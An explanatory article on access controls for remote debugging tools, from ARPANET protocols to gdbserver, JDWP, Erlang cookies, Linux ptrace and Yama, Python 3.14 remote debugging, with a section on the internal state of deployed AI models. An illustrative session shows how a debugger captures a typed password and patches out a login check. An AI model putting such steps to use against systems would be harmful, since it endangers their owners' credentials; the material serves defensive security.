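# Access Controls for Remote Debugging and Introspection of Running Systems, Including Deployed AI Models

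## What remote debugging tools can do to a running system

Remote debugging means finding faults in a program on one machine with a tool that runs on another. The tool can usually pause the program, read and change its memory, and resume it. Engineers have worked this way since the early years of the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, because networked machines are far apart and the people who understand them cannot travel to each one. An intruder could use the same tool to copy a program's secrets or change what it does. Systems therefore restrict who can connect and what a connected tool can read or change, and they require approval for some sessions.

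A node is one machine, or one instance of a program, in a networked system. Its internal state is everything the running program holds in memory and in the processor's registers (small stores inside the processor), including data, keys, code, and settings. Introspection means reading that state other than through the program's normal inputs and outputs. A debug interface is an entry point that lets a tool read or change the state. The operator is the person or automated agent that runs or maintains the system, as distinct from its users.

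Authentication checks who is connecting, and authorization decides what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the same distinction. A system can correctly authenticate an engineer and still let her read memory she should not have access to.

A debugger lets the operator choose any memory address to read while the program is running, and usually lets her write there too. Ordinary logs and metrics expose only what someone chose in advance. A log consists of lines that programmers wrote code to emit, and a metric is a number, such as requests per second, that the program counts and publishes. A log can still expose a secret if a careless programmer logs a password, but reading it cannot change the program's code.

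### What engineers wanted the tools for

By 1975, the programmers who maintained the ARPANET's packet switches, called IMPs, had been debugging them over the network for some years. *Response Time in Cross-network Debugging* (Beeler, 1975) describes a debugger that Beeler's own group at the engineering firm BBN split in two. A large PDP-10 computer did the complicated work, while a small piece of software inside the target, a PDP-11 minicomputer, handled only simple operations such as examining a location, changing it, starting or stopping. Beeler timed a standard session of 35 commands, 16 of which read a word of memory and one of which wrote a word. The average wait per command was 1.60 seconds with both machines at BBN and 1.73 seconds with the PDP-11 in California, at least nine IMPs away. Two ten-minute sessions on differently loaded machines are limited evidence, but they reasonably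 support the practical conclusion that distance was no great obstacle to debugging.

BBN's *The ARPANET Pluribus IMP Program* (1978) describes a later packet switch with a built-in debugging system that an operator could use from the attached terminal or remotely.

*Loader Debugger Protocol* (Welles and Milliken, 1984) specified over forty commands for loading programs into distant machines, debugging them, and taking memory dumps (copies of a program's memory at one moment, saved as files). A packet switch cannot pause for long, so Welles and Milliken considered a breakpoint, a marked place where the program stops, to be of limited use if the whole node stood still while the engineer sent commands. Their protocol let the engineer send a list of commands ahead of time. The node ran the list by itself whenever the program reached a given instruction or changed a given memory location, and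 otherwise kept carrying traffic.

### One session under the 1974 protocol

*Network Debugging Protocol* (Mader, 1974), also known as RFC 643, describes the protocol behind BBN's debugger, which let a remote host control processes (running programs) on a PDP-11. Each command has a numeric code, a process number, two 16-bit arguments and, if needed, a string of bytes. The PDP-11 returns the same code if the command succeeds and sets an extra bit if it fails.

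Suppose a PDP-11 runs a login program as process 5, and the person using the remote debugger knows the program's memory layout. The program and its addresses are made up, but the commands and replies are Mader's.

| Remote host sends | PDP-11 returns | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DEBUG, process 5 | DEBUGGING | The remote host gains the right to debug the process |
| STOP | STOPPED | The login program halts |
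| BREAK at address 2040 | BROKE | A breakpoint now sits just after the code that takes in a typed password |
| RESUME | RESUMED | The program runs until a user types a password |
| (nothing) | BPT, with the contents of the registers | The program reaches the breakpoint and halts; the PDP-11 reports this unprompted |
| EXAMINE, 8 bytes at 3100 | CONTENTS, with the 8 bytes | The remote host has the password |
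| DEPOSIT, 2 bytes at 2064 | DEPOSITED | A new instruction overwrites the old one |
| PROCEED BPT | PROCEEDING BPT | The program runs on, altered |
| UNBREAK at 2040 | UNBROKE | The breakpoint is gone |
| END DEBUG | END DEBUG | The session closes |

A remote party with debugger access can read a typed password even on a system that stores passwords only in scrambled form. The login program has to hold the password in plain form briefly to check it, and the remote party can set a breakpoint to pause the program at that moment.

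The two-byte write replaces a single PDP-11 instruction, a conditional branch that sent the program to its rejection routine when the passwords differed, with one that does nothing. From then on the program accepts any password. The specification does not require END DEBUG to undo a deposit, so the change stays in memory until someone reloads the program or writes the old bytes back. The user whose login triggered the change would notice a pause at most.

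A remote host could also get past the password check once without changing the code. Another of Mader's commands, DEPOSIT STATE VECTOR, overwrites the registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction. The host could set that address to an instruction after the check. Other commands create and destroy whole processes.

### What the PDP-11 checked

Mader specifies that the PDP-11 should grant a DEBUG request unless the process does not exist or another remote host already has permission to debug it. Later commands succeed only for the host that is debugging the process. This rule sensibly keeps two debuggers from interfering with each other's work, but it does not consider who is using the remote host. Every message carries the number of the host that sent it, and an implementer was free to make the PDP-11 check that number against a list of approved machines. The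 specification contains no such list, and a host number would identify only a machine, which many people might share.

There was one barrier at the sending end. The protocol bypassed the ARPANET's ordinary host-to-host layer, and on TENEX, the operating system of BBN's larger machines, this required privileged system calls that an ordinary user presumably could not make. But this protects the PDP-11 only as long as every other machine on the network enforces a similar restriction and keeps its administrators' passwords safe.

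There was already reason to doubt that they did. Seven months before Mader's memo, Metcalfe (1973), in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, warned that sites used to physical limits on access had not yet secured themselves against remote use. People chose passwords that were easy to guess. The TIP, a node that let terminals dial in to the network, did not require users to identify themselves. In the preceding weeks someone had crashed at least two major hosts under suspicious circumstances, and two high school students had compromised the administrator's password on a third system. A person with that password on a TENEX machine could probably have used the privileged calls too.

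Later versions improved reliability but added no check on who was connecting. *XNET Formats for Internet Protocol Version 4* (Haverty, 1980) added sequence numbers, checksums and acknowledgements, because internet packets can arrive twice, out of order or not at all. The target had to avoid carrying out duplicate DEPOSIT commands. Each session also got its own port number, which Haverty suggested deriving from the time of day. This distinguished sessions but did not restrict access. In Welles and Milliken's protocol, a session opens with a four-byte HELLO command that is all header, so it has no room for a name or password. The reply describes the target's type, protocol version and features. None of the nine error codes that the target can return means "not permitted". Limited space may partly explain this, since Welles and Milliken note that many targets had little room for code, though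 a short password would not have taken much.

Remote debuggers still use this arrangement from the ARPANET era. GDB, the GNU Debugger, works with a companion program, gdbserver, that runs on the remote machine. The project's security policy, which Burgess (2024) added to the source code in *gdb*, states that the connection between the two has neither authentication nor encryption and is "by design insecure". Under the policy, users are responsible for protecting the connection, and their failure to do so does not count as a security bug in either program. The GDB manual accordingly tells users not to run gdbserver on a public network.

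### Why access amounts to control

Even a debugger that can only read memory can expose the keys and passwords a program uses with other services. A web application, for example, logs in to its database with a password, and a server proves its identity with a private key. Unless special hardware does that work, the program must hold the secret in usable form when using it. Anyone who reads the secret can then use it from another machine, and nothing in the request distinguishes that person from the program. The damage spreads to machines the debugger never touched and continues after the session ends, until someone notices and revokes the secret. A memory dump carries the same risk, which grows as people copy the file.

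A remote party who can write to a program's memory can use that program's permissions. An operating system grants a program the right to open certain files or reach certain nodes without checking whether the instructions in memory are still the ones its programmers wrote, so the program keeps those rights even after its instructions are changed. In the session above, the remote party did not need permission to admit users because the login program already had it.

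Reading and writing can also each enable the other. A key obtained by reading may give access to an administrator's account, which allows writing. An altered instruction can copy out data that the debugger could not read directly. Burgess writes that a GDB connection allows arbitrary code execution with the remote user's privileges, making it possible to read and download any resource that this user can access.

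An intruder can also use a debugger inconspicuously. Command lists in the 1984 protocol could include MOVE, which sends a block of memory to the remote host. If the target supported the optional feature of watching a memory location for changes, an intruder could attach such a list to the location where a program stores incoming passwords. The target would then send out a copy every time the contents changed, while continuing to run.

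The main limit on this claim is the remote user's privileges, which Burgess mentions. If gdbserver runs under an account that cannot open valuable files or reach other nodes, and the program being debugged holds no keys, then control of that program is of little use to an attacker. Engineers isolate risky programs for this reason, although a flaw in the isolation can expose the rest of the machine.

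Some tools expose only part of a system. Mader's EXAMINE fails for bytes outside the process's own address space, so on a machine that gives each process separate memory, a debugger confined to one process may be unable to reach another's key. A tool that shows only which function is running exposes even less. A read-only counter of requests will seldom contain a secret, though its figures might interest a competitor. Some systems keep their keys in separate hardware that signs messages on request but never releases the key, so someone who can only read the program's memory cannot copy it. Someone who can write to the program may still be able to make it request signatures, but only while the altered program has access to that hardware.

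Debug access gives control over what a process holds and what it is allowed to do. These vary greatly between processes, so an operator has to look at both to judge how dangerous a debug interface is.

### The state of a deployed AI model

A deployed AI model is also a running program with internal state. The software that runs it, called an inference server, loads the model's weights, takes in requests, computes answers and sends them back. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. They stay the same from one request to the next, and the same set can serve many users. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the server usually caches numbers computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache depends on what a particular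 user has written. The configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text) and settings such as which weights to load and how long an answer may be. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines. Changing the weights or the configuration can change the model's answers. Changing activations during a run, which researchers call steering, can also change them.

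### Four questions for any control

On any system, a control on this kind of access has to address some of the same four questions, including who can connect and what they may touch. Who can connect depends on network reach and authentication. Mader's specification allowed any host that could get a message to the PDP-11. A debugger might have access to one process or the whole machine, and it might be allowed to read but not write.

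An operator can have standing permission to access a running system, or each session can need consent. Under two-person approval, an action goes ahead only if a second authorized person agrees. A company may say that its staff cannot look inside a running system, and its customers may want better evidence than its word. Confidential computing tries to make such a promise enforceable through hardware isolation meant to keep a program's memory from the machine's own administrators. Remote attestation is meant to let people elsewhere check that the promise is being kept, using a statement signed by the hardware that lists which software and settings the machine is running.

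## Who can connect: network exposure and authentication

A program that accepts connections over a network listens on a port, a number that identifies which program on the machine an incoming message is for. Seven kinds of control can restrict access to a debug interface over the network. The developers may have left the interface out or switched it off. If it is running, it may accept connections only from its own machine. A firewall may block the connection, or operators may have to connect through an encrypted tunnel. The interface can then require a secret that all operators share, a credential that belongs to one person, or a certificate.

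### Leaving the interface out

Removing or disabling the debugging interface is the strongest control because it leaves nothing to connect to, but the operator loses the ability to debug. Developers can leave the debugging code out of the build or turn it off in the settings. A setting is easier to reverse, both for an engineer who needs to find a fault and for an intruder who can change the configuration.

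VxWorks, an operating system for embedded devices, has run in Apple's AirPort wireless access points and in the Mars rovers. It came with a debug agent that manufacturers needed during product development. *Wind River Systems VxWorks debug service enabled by default* (Allar, 2010) warned that the agent was on unless a manufacturer removed it, and that it let remote parties read and write memory and call functions. The agent had no authentication. Programs on VxWorks generally ran with the highest privileges and had little protection from one another, at least in version 5, so anyone who could reach the agent controlled the device.

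The security company Rapid7 (2010) surveyed over 3.1 billion internet addresses and found the agent exposed on more than 250,000 systems, or about one address in 12,000. Scanning records show that an unknown party had already searched for the same service through most of 2006.

Wind River, which makes VxWorks, had already advised manufacturers in its programmer's guide that they would "likely want to remove" the agent from production systems. Many manufacturers evidently did not. Buyers could not easily fix the problem themselves, because removing the agent meant rebuilding the device's software. Siemens issued corrected versions for several of its telephone systems, but not for one affected product that it had stopped supporting years before. Owners of an unsupported device could only put it behind a firewall or replace it.

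The Java Debug Wire Protocol (JDWP) lets a developer inspect a running Java program. Most Java applications leave it off by default, but some popular ones start it automatically in debug mode, and a developer may not realise that this opens a port. JDWP has no authentication of its own. Wiz's *Exposed JDWP Exploited in the Wild* reports a 2025 attack on a honeypot, a decoy server that the security company's researchers put online to observe attackers. The server ran TeamCity, a tool for building and releasing software, with its JDWP port open. Attackers compromised it within a few hours, and the same thing happened when the researchers repeated the test. In the incident that Wiz describes in detail, the intruder installed a cryptocurrency miner and set it to restart after every reboot, and closing the debug port afterwards would not have removed it.

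Using data from the monitoring company GreyNoise, Wiz also found that more than 6,000 IP addresses had scanned for JDWP in the previous 90 days. Scanners may therefore find the port even if a developer opens it for only an afternoon.

TeleMessage's failure in May 2025 involved a diagnostic address on a web server that required no password. The company sold modified versions of Signal and other messaging apps that archived customers' messages, and Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, used one of them. TeleMessage's archive server ran Spring Boot Actuator, a set of web addresses that report on the condition of a Java application. One of them returned a heap dump, a copy of the data in a Java program's memory. Anyone on the internet who opened that address received a file of roughly 150 MB. The hacker who found it needed "about 15-20 minutes", according to *How the knock-off Signal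 app used by Trump officials got hacked* (2025).

*Checking the Scope of CVE-2025-48927* (h0wdy, 2025) explains that these heap dumps could contain usernames and passwords in plain text. Some also held customers' messages. After requesting one dump, a person could request another a few seconds later. *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* (2025) describes a collection of thousands of dumps, all taken on 4 May.

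MITRE (2025), which maintains the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, classed the flaw as an insecure default and scored it 5.3 out of 10, with a low effect on confidentiality. That score looks too low for an address that returns passwords. On 1 July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to its own entry in the MITRE record. GreyNoise (2025) gives the date as 14 July, which appears to be a mistake.

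Newer versions of Spring Boot do not expose the heap dump by default, but TeleMessage had kept the older configuration. It is hard to tell how many others have done so. In July 2025 h0wdy found 334 addresses running Actuator, 217 of them with a general information page open, and took this as a bad sign. This is weak evidence, because h0wdy advises blocking everything except that page and a health check, so a server that followed the advice would be among the 217.

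### Listening only to the local machine

A machine usually has several network interfaces, such as wired and wireless ones. It also has a loopback interface, with the address 127.0.0.1, which carries messages between programs on the same machine. If a debug interface listens only on loopback, which is called local binding, other machines cannot connect to it directly.

Operators sometimes think a service accepts only local connections when it does not. In Erlang, a programming language and runtime for distributed systems, each running instance, or node, has a name. In *Distillery node defaults*, a thread on a forum for Elixir, which runs on the same system, a developer asked about a packaging tool that put the local address 127.0.0.1 in the node's name. He assumed this prevented outside connections. Another member replied that the name doesn't affect where the node listens, and that it listens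 on every interface unless the operator changes a separate setting.

A debug port correctly bound to the local machine is still open to every program on that machine, including the web browser. Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading responses from another, and they distinguish sites mainly by name. In a DNS rebinding attack, the owner of a malicious site changes the network address for the site's name to that of the visitor's own machine. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the site's script communicate with any program listening there. *CVE-2018-7160 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this weakness in the debug interface of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. If a developer opened a malicious page while debugging, the page's owner could have run code on the developer's machine. The page could also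 have reached debug ports on other machines in the local network.

A debug interface can block this attack by checking the site name the browser includes in each request and refusing any name that does not belong to the local machine. Requiring a secret also works, as long as the malicious page cannot learn it.

A malicious program that the user has installed by accident is harder to keep out. Google faced this problem in Chrome, which has a remote debugging interface for developers. When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the user on later visits. A thief who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password. In 2024 Google announced a form of encryption meant to stop other programs from reading Chrome's stored cookies. According to *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025), these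 thefts fell substantially, but more attackers then began to use the debugging interface, which gives access to the decrypted cookies.

From version 136, Chrome ignores the two command-line switches that turn on remote debugging if they are used with the default data directory, which holds the user's real cookies and settings. A developer has to specify a different directory, which has a different encryption key. According to Google's release notes for businesses, the rule applies on Windows, Linux and macOS. Chrome still does not check who is connecting, but a debugger that connects this way gets a profile without the user's logins. Harris cites internal data for the rise in attacks but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the rise is.

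The restriction made one route harder but left others open. Gomez (2026) showed in *Return of the Cookie Monster* that code already running on a computer could switch on debugging inside a live browser without the restricted switches. By then, Google had opened a supervised route to the real profile because developers wanted AI coding agents to work in pages that need a login. As described in Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025), the user must first enable the feature. Chrome then asks for permission at each new session and displays a banner until the session ends.

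### Firewalls and tunnels

A firewall passes or drops network messages according to rules, usually about the sender's address and the port. It can protect a debug interface whose software nobody can change, so Allar recommended one for VxWorks devices until manufacturers issued fixes. Its weakness is that an address, like a host number on the ARPANET, identifies a machine at best. An attacker could also forge the sender's address, because the VxWorks agent acted on single messages without first exchanging others to confirm where they came from. The replies would go to the forged address, but the attacker wouldn't need them to do damage by writing to memory.

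A rule that blocks one port may miss others. Each machine that runs Erlang nodes has a port mapper, a small directory service that listens on a fixed port and gives anyone who asks the names and ports of the nodes there. The nodes listen on their own ports, which can change each time they start. If an operator blocks only the port mapper, the nodes are still reachable. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Exposed EPMD* therefore advises closing every port that the application does not need.

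Shadowserver's *Accessible Erlang Port Mapper Daemon Report* counted about 116,000 port mappers reachable from the internet on 1 June 2022. *Publicly Exposed Distribution* (Männchen, 2024) reported more than 85,000 in December 2024, about half of them on servers running RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. The scans may have used different methods, so the drop could be smaller than it looks. When a port mapper is reachable, the nodes behind it often are too, but not always.

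Operators who have to debug from elsewhere can use an encrypted tunnel. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Distribution Protocol and EPMD* recommends SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, or a virtual private network (VPN). With SSH, the debug interface listens only on loopback. The engineer logs in to the machine, and SSH encrypts her debugger's messages, carries them there, and delivers them to the port as local traffic. This prevents anyone watching the network from reading the session and requires a login to start one. GDB's developers leave it to users to protect its connections, and a tunnel is a practical way to do so.

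The tunnel ends before the debug interface, which still accepts any connection from within the server. Another person with an ordinary account there could connect and gain the permissions of the program being debugged. A VPN typically gives the engineer's laptop access to a whole network, so malware on the laptop may be able to reach everything she can.

### Secrets that operators share

The simplest check the interface itself can make is to require a secret. Erlang nodes use a short text value called a cookie (unrelated to browser cookies). By default, each node reads it from a file in the user's home directory that only that user may read. Two nodes can connect if they have the same cookie.

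Erlang/OTP's *Distribution Protocol* sets out how a node proves that it has the cookie without sending it:

1. The node that receives the connection sends a random 32-bit number.
2. The connecting node combines the number with its cookie, computes a 16-byte digest of the result with the MD5 hash function, and sends the digest along with a random number of its own.
3. The receiving node makes the same calculation, and closes the connection if the digests differ.
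4. If they match, it answers the second number in the same way, so that the connecting node can check it too.

The random numbers keep an eavesdropper from replaying an old answer. But an eavesdropper who has recorded a number and its digest can try possible cookies on her own computer until one produces the same digest, so a guessable cookie gives little protection. After the handshake there are no more checks and the session is unencrypted by default, so an attacker who can insert messages into it can take it over. The protocol's designers accepted this as a compromise between safety and speed.

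A node that passes the cookie check has full control of the node it connects to. Erlang lets a program on one node start programs on another as if they were on the same machine, and the cookie sets no limits, such as read-only access. By default, if node A connects to node B, and B is connected to C, then A also connects to C. Anyone who has the cookie and can reach one node therefore controls every node connected to it. Erlang/OTP's *Distributed Erlang System* describes the cookie as security "against accidental misuse", such as a node joining the wrong cluster. It works well for that, but when operators use it to keep out attackers, those attackers are "one secret value away" from running commands, in the words of RabbitMQ's *Security Best Practices* (2024).

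Packages of CouchDB, a database written in Erlang, used to come with the same publicly known default cookie, the secret used to authenticate connections. They also opened a port on all network interfaces, partly so that engineers could inspect the running database. Anyone who could reach the port could use the cookie to become an administrator. Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2022-24706* (2022) reports that the database now refuses to start with the old cookie and that its packages bind the port to the local machine. Installations that had always blocked outside access to the port, such as with a firewall, were not vulnerable even with the default cookie.

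A well-chosen secret can also fail if the software checks it badly. VxWorks had an optional login for file transfer and terminal access, separate from the debug agent. Rapid7 found that the login's custom hash function reduced all possible passwords to about 210,000 values, and realistic passwords to about 8,000. Many different passwords therefore opened the same account. Since the device never locked anyone out after failed attempts, an automated guesser got into a test device in about two hours.

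### Credentials for people and certificates for machines

The system cannot distinguish between twelve engineers who share a cookie. If one leaves the company, the others have to change the cookie on every node, and if one misuses it, the records may not show who. If each engineer has their own credential, such as an SSH key, an administrator can revoke one engineer's access without affecting the others and can see whose key opened a session.

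Attackers can still steal a personal credential, or bypass it by stealing the session token the system issues after login, as the Chrome attackers did with browser cookies. If the tunnel checks the credential, the debug interface behind it cannot identify which engineer is connected.

Certificates give each machine its own identity. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority both sides trust, that a public key belongs to a particular name. In TLS, the encryption protocol that secure websites use, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and each side proves it has the private key that matches its certificate. This stops eavesdroppers and impostors, and an attacker can no longer get in with only a stolen Erlang cookie.

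The operator has to turn on authentication for both ends of the connection. The basic configuration in Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Distribution over TLS* requires a certificate for the server but not for the client. The server needs one setting to check client certificates and another to reject clients that present none, though the second is now the default when the first is on. Erlang also lets an operator list the nodes that may connect. Without the certificate checks, any node can connect regardless of the list, even if traffic is encrypted, because the server has no proof of the name a client gives.

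A certificate doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the machine it belongs to, because the intruder can use the private key there. In an Erlang cluster, that key gives access to all the other nodes, just as the cookie does.

### When an internal network can be trusted

Operators often defend an open debug port on the grounds that outsiders cannot reach the internal network it is on. Authentication certificates expire, sometimes during an emergency when an engineer needs the debugger, and a small team may reasonably prefer a firewall it understands to a certificate system it does not. Erlang's designers also assumed that outsiders could not reach the network, and they warn operators who use its unencrypted connections to keep attackers off it.

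The defence holds when every machine that can reach the port already has at least as much access as the port would give it. Suppose three database servers hold the same data and keys, and share a network that nothing else can join. An intruder who takes over one server gains little from a debug port on the other two. The defence also requires that nobody browse the web from that network, because a malicious page could reach the port through the browser.

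Most internal networks contain a mix of systems. A company might have 40 machines behind a firewall, including one that runs a public web server and another that runs a payroll program with an open Java debug port. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the web server to run commands on it can then connect to the payroll program from an internal address, without crossing the firewall. The debug port requires no authentication, so the intruder can read the payroll database's password from memory. If each machine had a 1 per cent chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 40 was compromised would be about 33 per cent. The payroll program would be exposed to that whole risk, however carefully its own staff maintained it. The same would be true of an inference server with an open administration port.

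Rapid7's survey, which covered only addresses on the public internet, found 250,000 systems with such ports. The total was very likely higher, because the researcher behind the survey said that nearly every company network he had tested contained further affected devices. He gave no count, and those networks were probably not a representative sample.

The company in the example could let only one well-guarded machine reach the debug port, so an intruder could attack the port from one machine rather than 39. It could also require a credential, which an intruder on that machine would still have to find. The two measures work best together because a single wrong setting can defeat either one. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation advises against using Erlang's own connections between an application and its database. A narrower interface, such as one that accepts only database queries, limits an intruder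 in the application to the queries the application could already make.

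## What a connected tool may touch: permission checks inside the system

A debugger's helper on the target machine, such as gdbserver, needs the operating system's permission to read another program's memory. The operating system applies the same check to the helper as to a debugger run locally. If an intruder gets past the network controls, this check still limits what the helper can reach.

Some debug interfaces bypass the operating system's permission check. A Java program with its debug port open, or an Erlang node, carries out debugging commands itself, and an operating system does not stop a program from reading its own memory. Hardware debug ports also bypass the check, because they reach memory without going through the operating system.

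### How Linux decides whether one process can trace another

Debuggers on Linux control other processes through a system call named ptrace, short for process trace. The kernel, the core of the operating system, first decides whether to allow it. The manual page *ptrace(2)* gives the order of the checks:

1. If the caller and the target are threads of the same process, the kernel allows access at once.
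2. Otherwise it compares user identities. A Linux process has three user IDs, because a program can start under one account and act under another. All three of the target's IDs must match the caller's user ID, and its group IDs must match the caller's group ID in the same way.
3. The kernel then reads the target's "dumpable" flag, which also determines whether the system may save a memory dump if the process crashes. Any value other than 1 means refusal.
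4. Security modules, which are add-ons to the kernel, can still refuse. One of them always runs, and it refuses a caller that lacks any special power the target has. Others, including one named Yama, are optional.
5. If nothing has refused, the kernel allows access.

Linux divides the administrator's authority into separate powers called capabilities. A process with the tracing capability, CAP_SYS_PTRACE, passes the identity check, the dumpable check and the check in the module that always runs, no matter who owns the target process.

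The identity check keeps a web server running under one account from reading the memory of a database running under another. The dumpable flag protects some programs from others run by the same user. For example, ssh-agent, which holds a user's private login keys, changes its own flag so the user's other programs cannot attach to it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page notes that many programs do not take this precaution.

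The kernel's developers have also made mistakes with the flag. NVD's *CVE-2026-46333 Detail* describes a flaw, made public in May 2026, in how the check treated threads that have no memory image. The flag describes a memory image, so it is meaningless for such a thread, but the kernel still used it to decide on other kinds of access. OSV's *CVE-2026-46333*, an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, scores it 7.1 out of 10, assuming the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine.

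Yama's developers wanted to stop an intruder from moving between one user's programs. A person's chat program, browser and SSH sessions normally run under the same account, so each passes the identity check for access to the others. An attacker who takes over the chat program can use it to attach to the browser or an SSH session and collect more credentials from memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, such attacks already exist, and most people would lose little if debuggers stopped working because they never use one.

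Yama has a setting, ptrace_scope, with four values. The table shows who can attach to a target that passes the other checks.

| Setting | An ordinary program, to one that it started | An ordinary program, to another one of the same user's | A program with the tracing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, classic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, restricted (Yama's default) | Yes | Only if the target has named it | Yes |
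| 2, admin-only | No | No | Yes |
| 3, no attach | No | No | No |

Under setting 1, a developer can still debug a program by starting it from the debugger, because the debugger is then the program's parent. A program can also name one other process that may attach to it. Chromium and Firefox do this for their crash handlers, which need to examine the browser after a failure.

Under setting 1, gdbserver running under an ordinary account can debug a program that it launches, but it cannot attach to a service that was already running. To attach, the operator has to give gdbserver the tracing capability or lower the setting. With the capability, anyone who reaches gdbserver's unauthenticated port can potentially attach to every process on the machine.

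Setting 2 does not stop an intruder who has the capability, since any process that has it can change the setting back to 0. Nobody can undo setting 3 without restarting the machine, so it suits a production server whose operators are willing to restart it before debugging it.

Yama gives less protection to programs that isolate themselves with a user namespace, a feature that gives a group of processes its own user IDs and capabilities. A process outside the namespace has every capability inside it, including the capability to trace processes, if it runs as the user who created the namespace. Under settings 1 and 2, the compromised chat program could therefore attach to a part of the browser that had sandboxed itself this way.

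Some reading is also still possible under every setting. The kernel distinguishes attaching to a process from "read" operations, which its developers consider less dangerous, and Yama restricts only attaching. The read operations include reading a process's environment variables, the settings it receives when it starts, which operators often use to pass in database passwords and access keys. Even under setting 3, another program of the same user can usually read these passwords and keys without attaching to the process.

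### Debug privilege on Windows and entitlements on macOS

Windows has separate permissions for reading and writing a process's memory. A program can typically get both for processes run by the same user, according to *PEP 768*, a proposal for debugging Python programs (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024). To access other processes, an account needs the debug privilege, SeDebugPrivilege. Even administrators may be unable to access some processes until this privilege is enabled, according to Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol*. Microsoft's *Security During Kernel-Mode Debugging* states that any user who has the privilege can start a debugging session on the kernel itself, and so control every process and every attached device. A company therefore cannot use this privilege to let an engineer debug only the payroll program.

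Apple's macOS bases debugging access more on the debugger's own permissions than on which user runs it. These permissions, called entitlements, are part of a program's code signature, so nobody can add one later without invalidating the signature. A debugger has to obtain access to its target through a system call. According to Galindo Salgado and colleagues, this call is open by default only to programs that run as root, the administrator's account, or have particular entitlements. Apple's developer tools also normally add an entitlement to test versions of the target program so that a debugger can attach, and developers are expected to leave it out of the released version. An intruder who has taken over a user's account therefore cannot simply write a new debugger and attach it to the user's released applications.

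### Acting with another person's permissions

When a remote debugger works through a helper program on the target machine, the operating system checks the permissions of the account running the helper, which may not belong to the person connecting. Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, debugs programs on other Windows machines through a helper called the Remote Debugging Monitor. Someone starts the monitor on the target machine and chooses who can connect. Microsoft's *Debugger Security*, in its edition for Visual Studio 2015, warns whoever starts the monitor that a user allowed to connect "is granted all your permissions on the computer".

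Suppose Alice can open the payroll files on a server and Ben cannot. Alice starts the monitor under her own account and lets Ben connect to debug a faulty printing program. Windows correctly authenticates Ben, but the monitor then opens processes as Alice, so Ben can use it to make one of her programs read the payroll files. The server's records would probably show that Alice opened them.

Alice has to limit what the monitor can access before Ben connects, for example by running it under an account that can reach only the printing program. Microsoft states that once a remote client has joined a debugging session of this general kind, there is no way to restrict which processes it can access. The same precaution applies to gdbserver and to any helper that accepts connections from people with fewer permissions than its own account. The monitor also has a mode with no authentication, which would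 give Alice's permissions to anyone who could reach the port.

A debugging session can also endanger the engineer's own machine. The program being debugged may contain malicious code that exploits a flaw in the debugger, and Microsoft advises engineers not to debug anything they would not be willing to run. Debuggers also load symbol files, which match memory addresses to names in the source code, and a corrupt symbol file can make the debugger do things the engineer did not intend. Ben could be at risk if an intruder had already altered the printing program.

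### Handing a script to a running Python program

Python 3.14 lets a tool run a script inside a Python program that is already running. Tools could do this before, but only by using a debugger such as GDB to force machine code into the process at whatever point it had reached. If the process was in the middle of allocating memory, the forced code could crash it. Galindo Salgado and colleagues designed a method in which Python itself picks a safe moment:

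1. The tool finds a table in the target's memory that gives the location of the fields meant for debuggers.
2. It writes the path of a Python source file into one of those fields, which holds 512 bytes.
3. It sets a flag to show that a request is waiting, and another that Python already checks regularly for interruptions.
4. At the next safe point, Python clears the request and raises an audit event, a notice that administrators can use to record or block an action.
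5. If nothing blocks it, Python opens the file and runs the code.

The script runs with all of the program's permissions and can access all of its data. A developer can trigger it with one function call, which returns immediately and doesn't indicate when the script has run.

Python does not check permissions itself when a tool attaches to a running program. The tool has to write to the program's memory, so it needs whatever permission the operating system requires for that. On Linux this is the ptrace check, and Yama's settings apply. Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that the feature therefore creates no new security concern, because anyone who can write to a process's memory and create files on the machine could already take control of it. They are right about permissions, but an intruder no longer needs the deep knowledge of Python's internals that they say kept most tools from attaching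 to Python programs before.

The tool passes a path by design, because writing the code itself into memory might let an attacker who can corrupt a process's memory, but not create files, use the feature to run code. With a path, such an attacker also needs a file to point to. Using a file carries a smaller risk. Python reads the file some time after the tool writes the path, and anyone who can replace it in the meantime can run different code inside the program. The tool therefore has to put the script where other users cannot write.

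An operator can turn off Python's remote debugging feature by setting the environment variable `PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG` to any value or by starting Python with `-X disable-remote-debug`. Whoever builds Python can leave the feature out with `--without-remote-debug`, which is the hardest of the three to reverse. None of these stops a tool such as GDB from attaching by the older method, so an operator who wants to keep all debuggers out has to use the operating system's controls, such as Yama.

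### Permissions for named parts of a device's state

Once the operating system lets a debugger attach to a process, the debugger can generally read all of that process's memory. Network routers and switches allow finer control. They present their state as a tree of named values, such as the number of packets a port has received, and rules can allow or deny access to these values by name.

Many devices report their state through SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol. RFC 3415, a standard from 2002, defines the access rules for the protocol's third version, SNMPv3. An administrator defines views, each of which includes some branches of the device's data tree and excludes others. If an included branch and an excluded branch overlap, the more specific one applies. The administrator puts users into groups and gives each group one view for reading and another for writing. A monitoring group,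 for example, could read every traffic counter and write nothing. The rules can also depend on how the user connected, so that a group sees less over an unencrypted connection.

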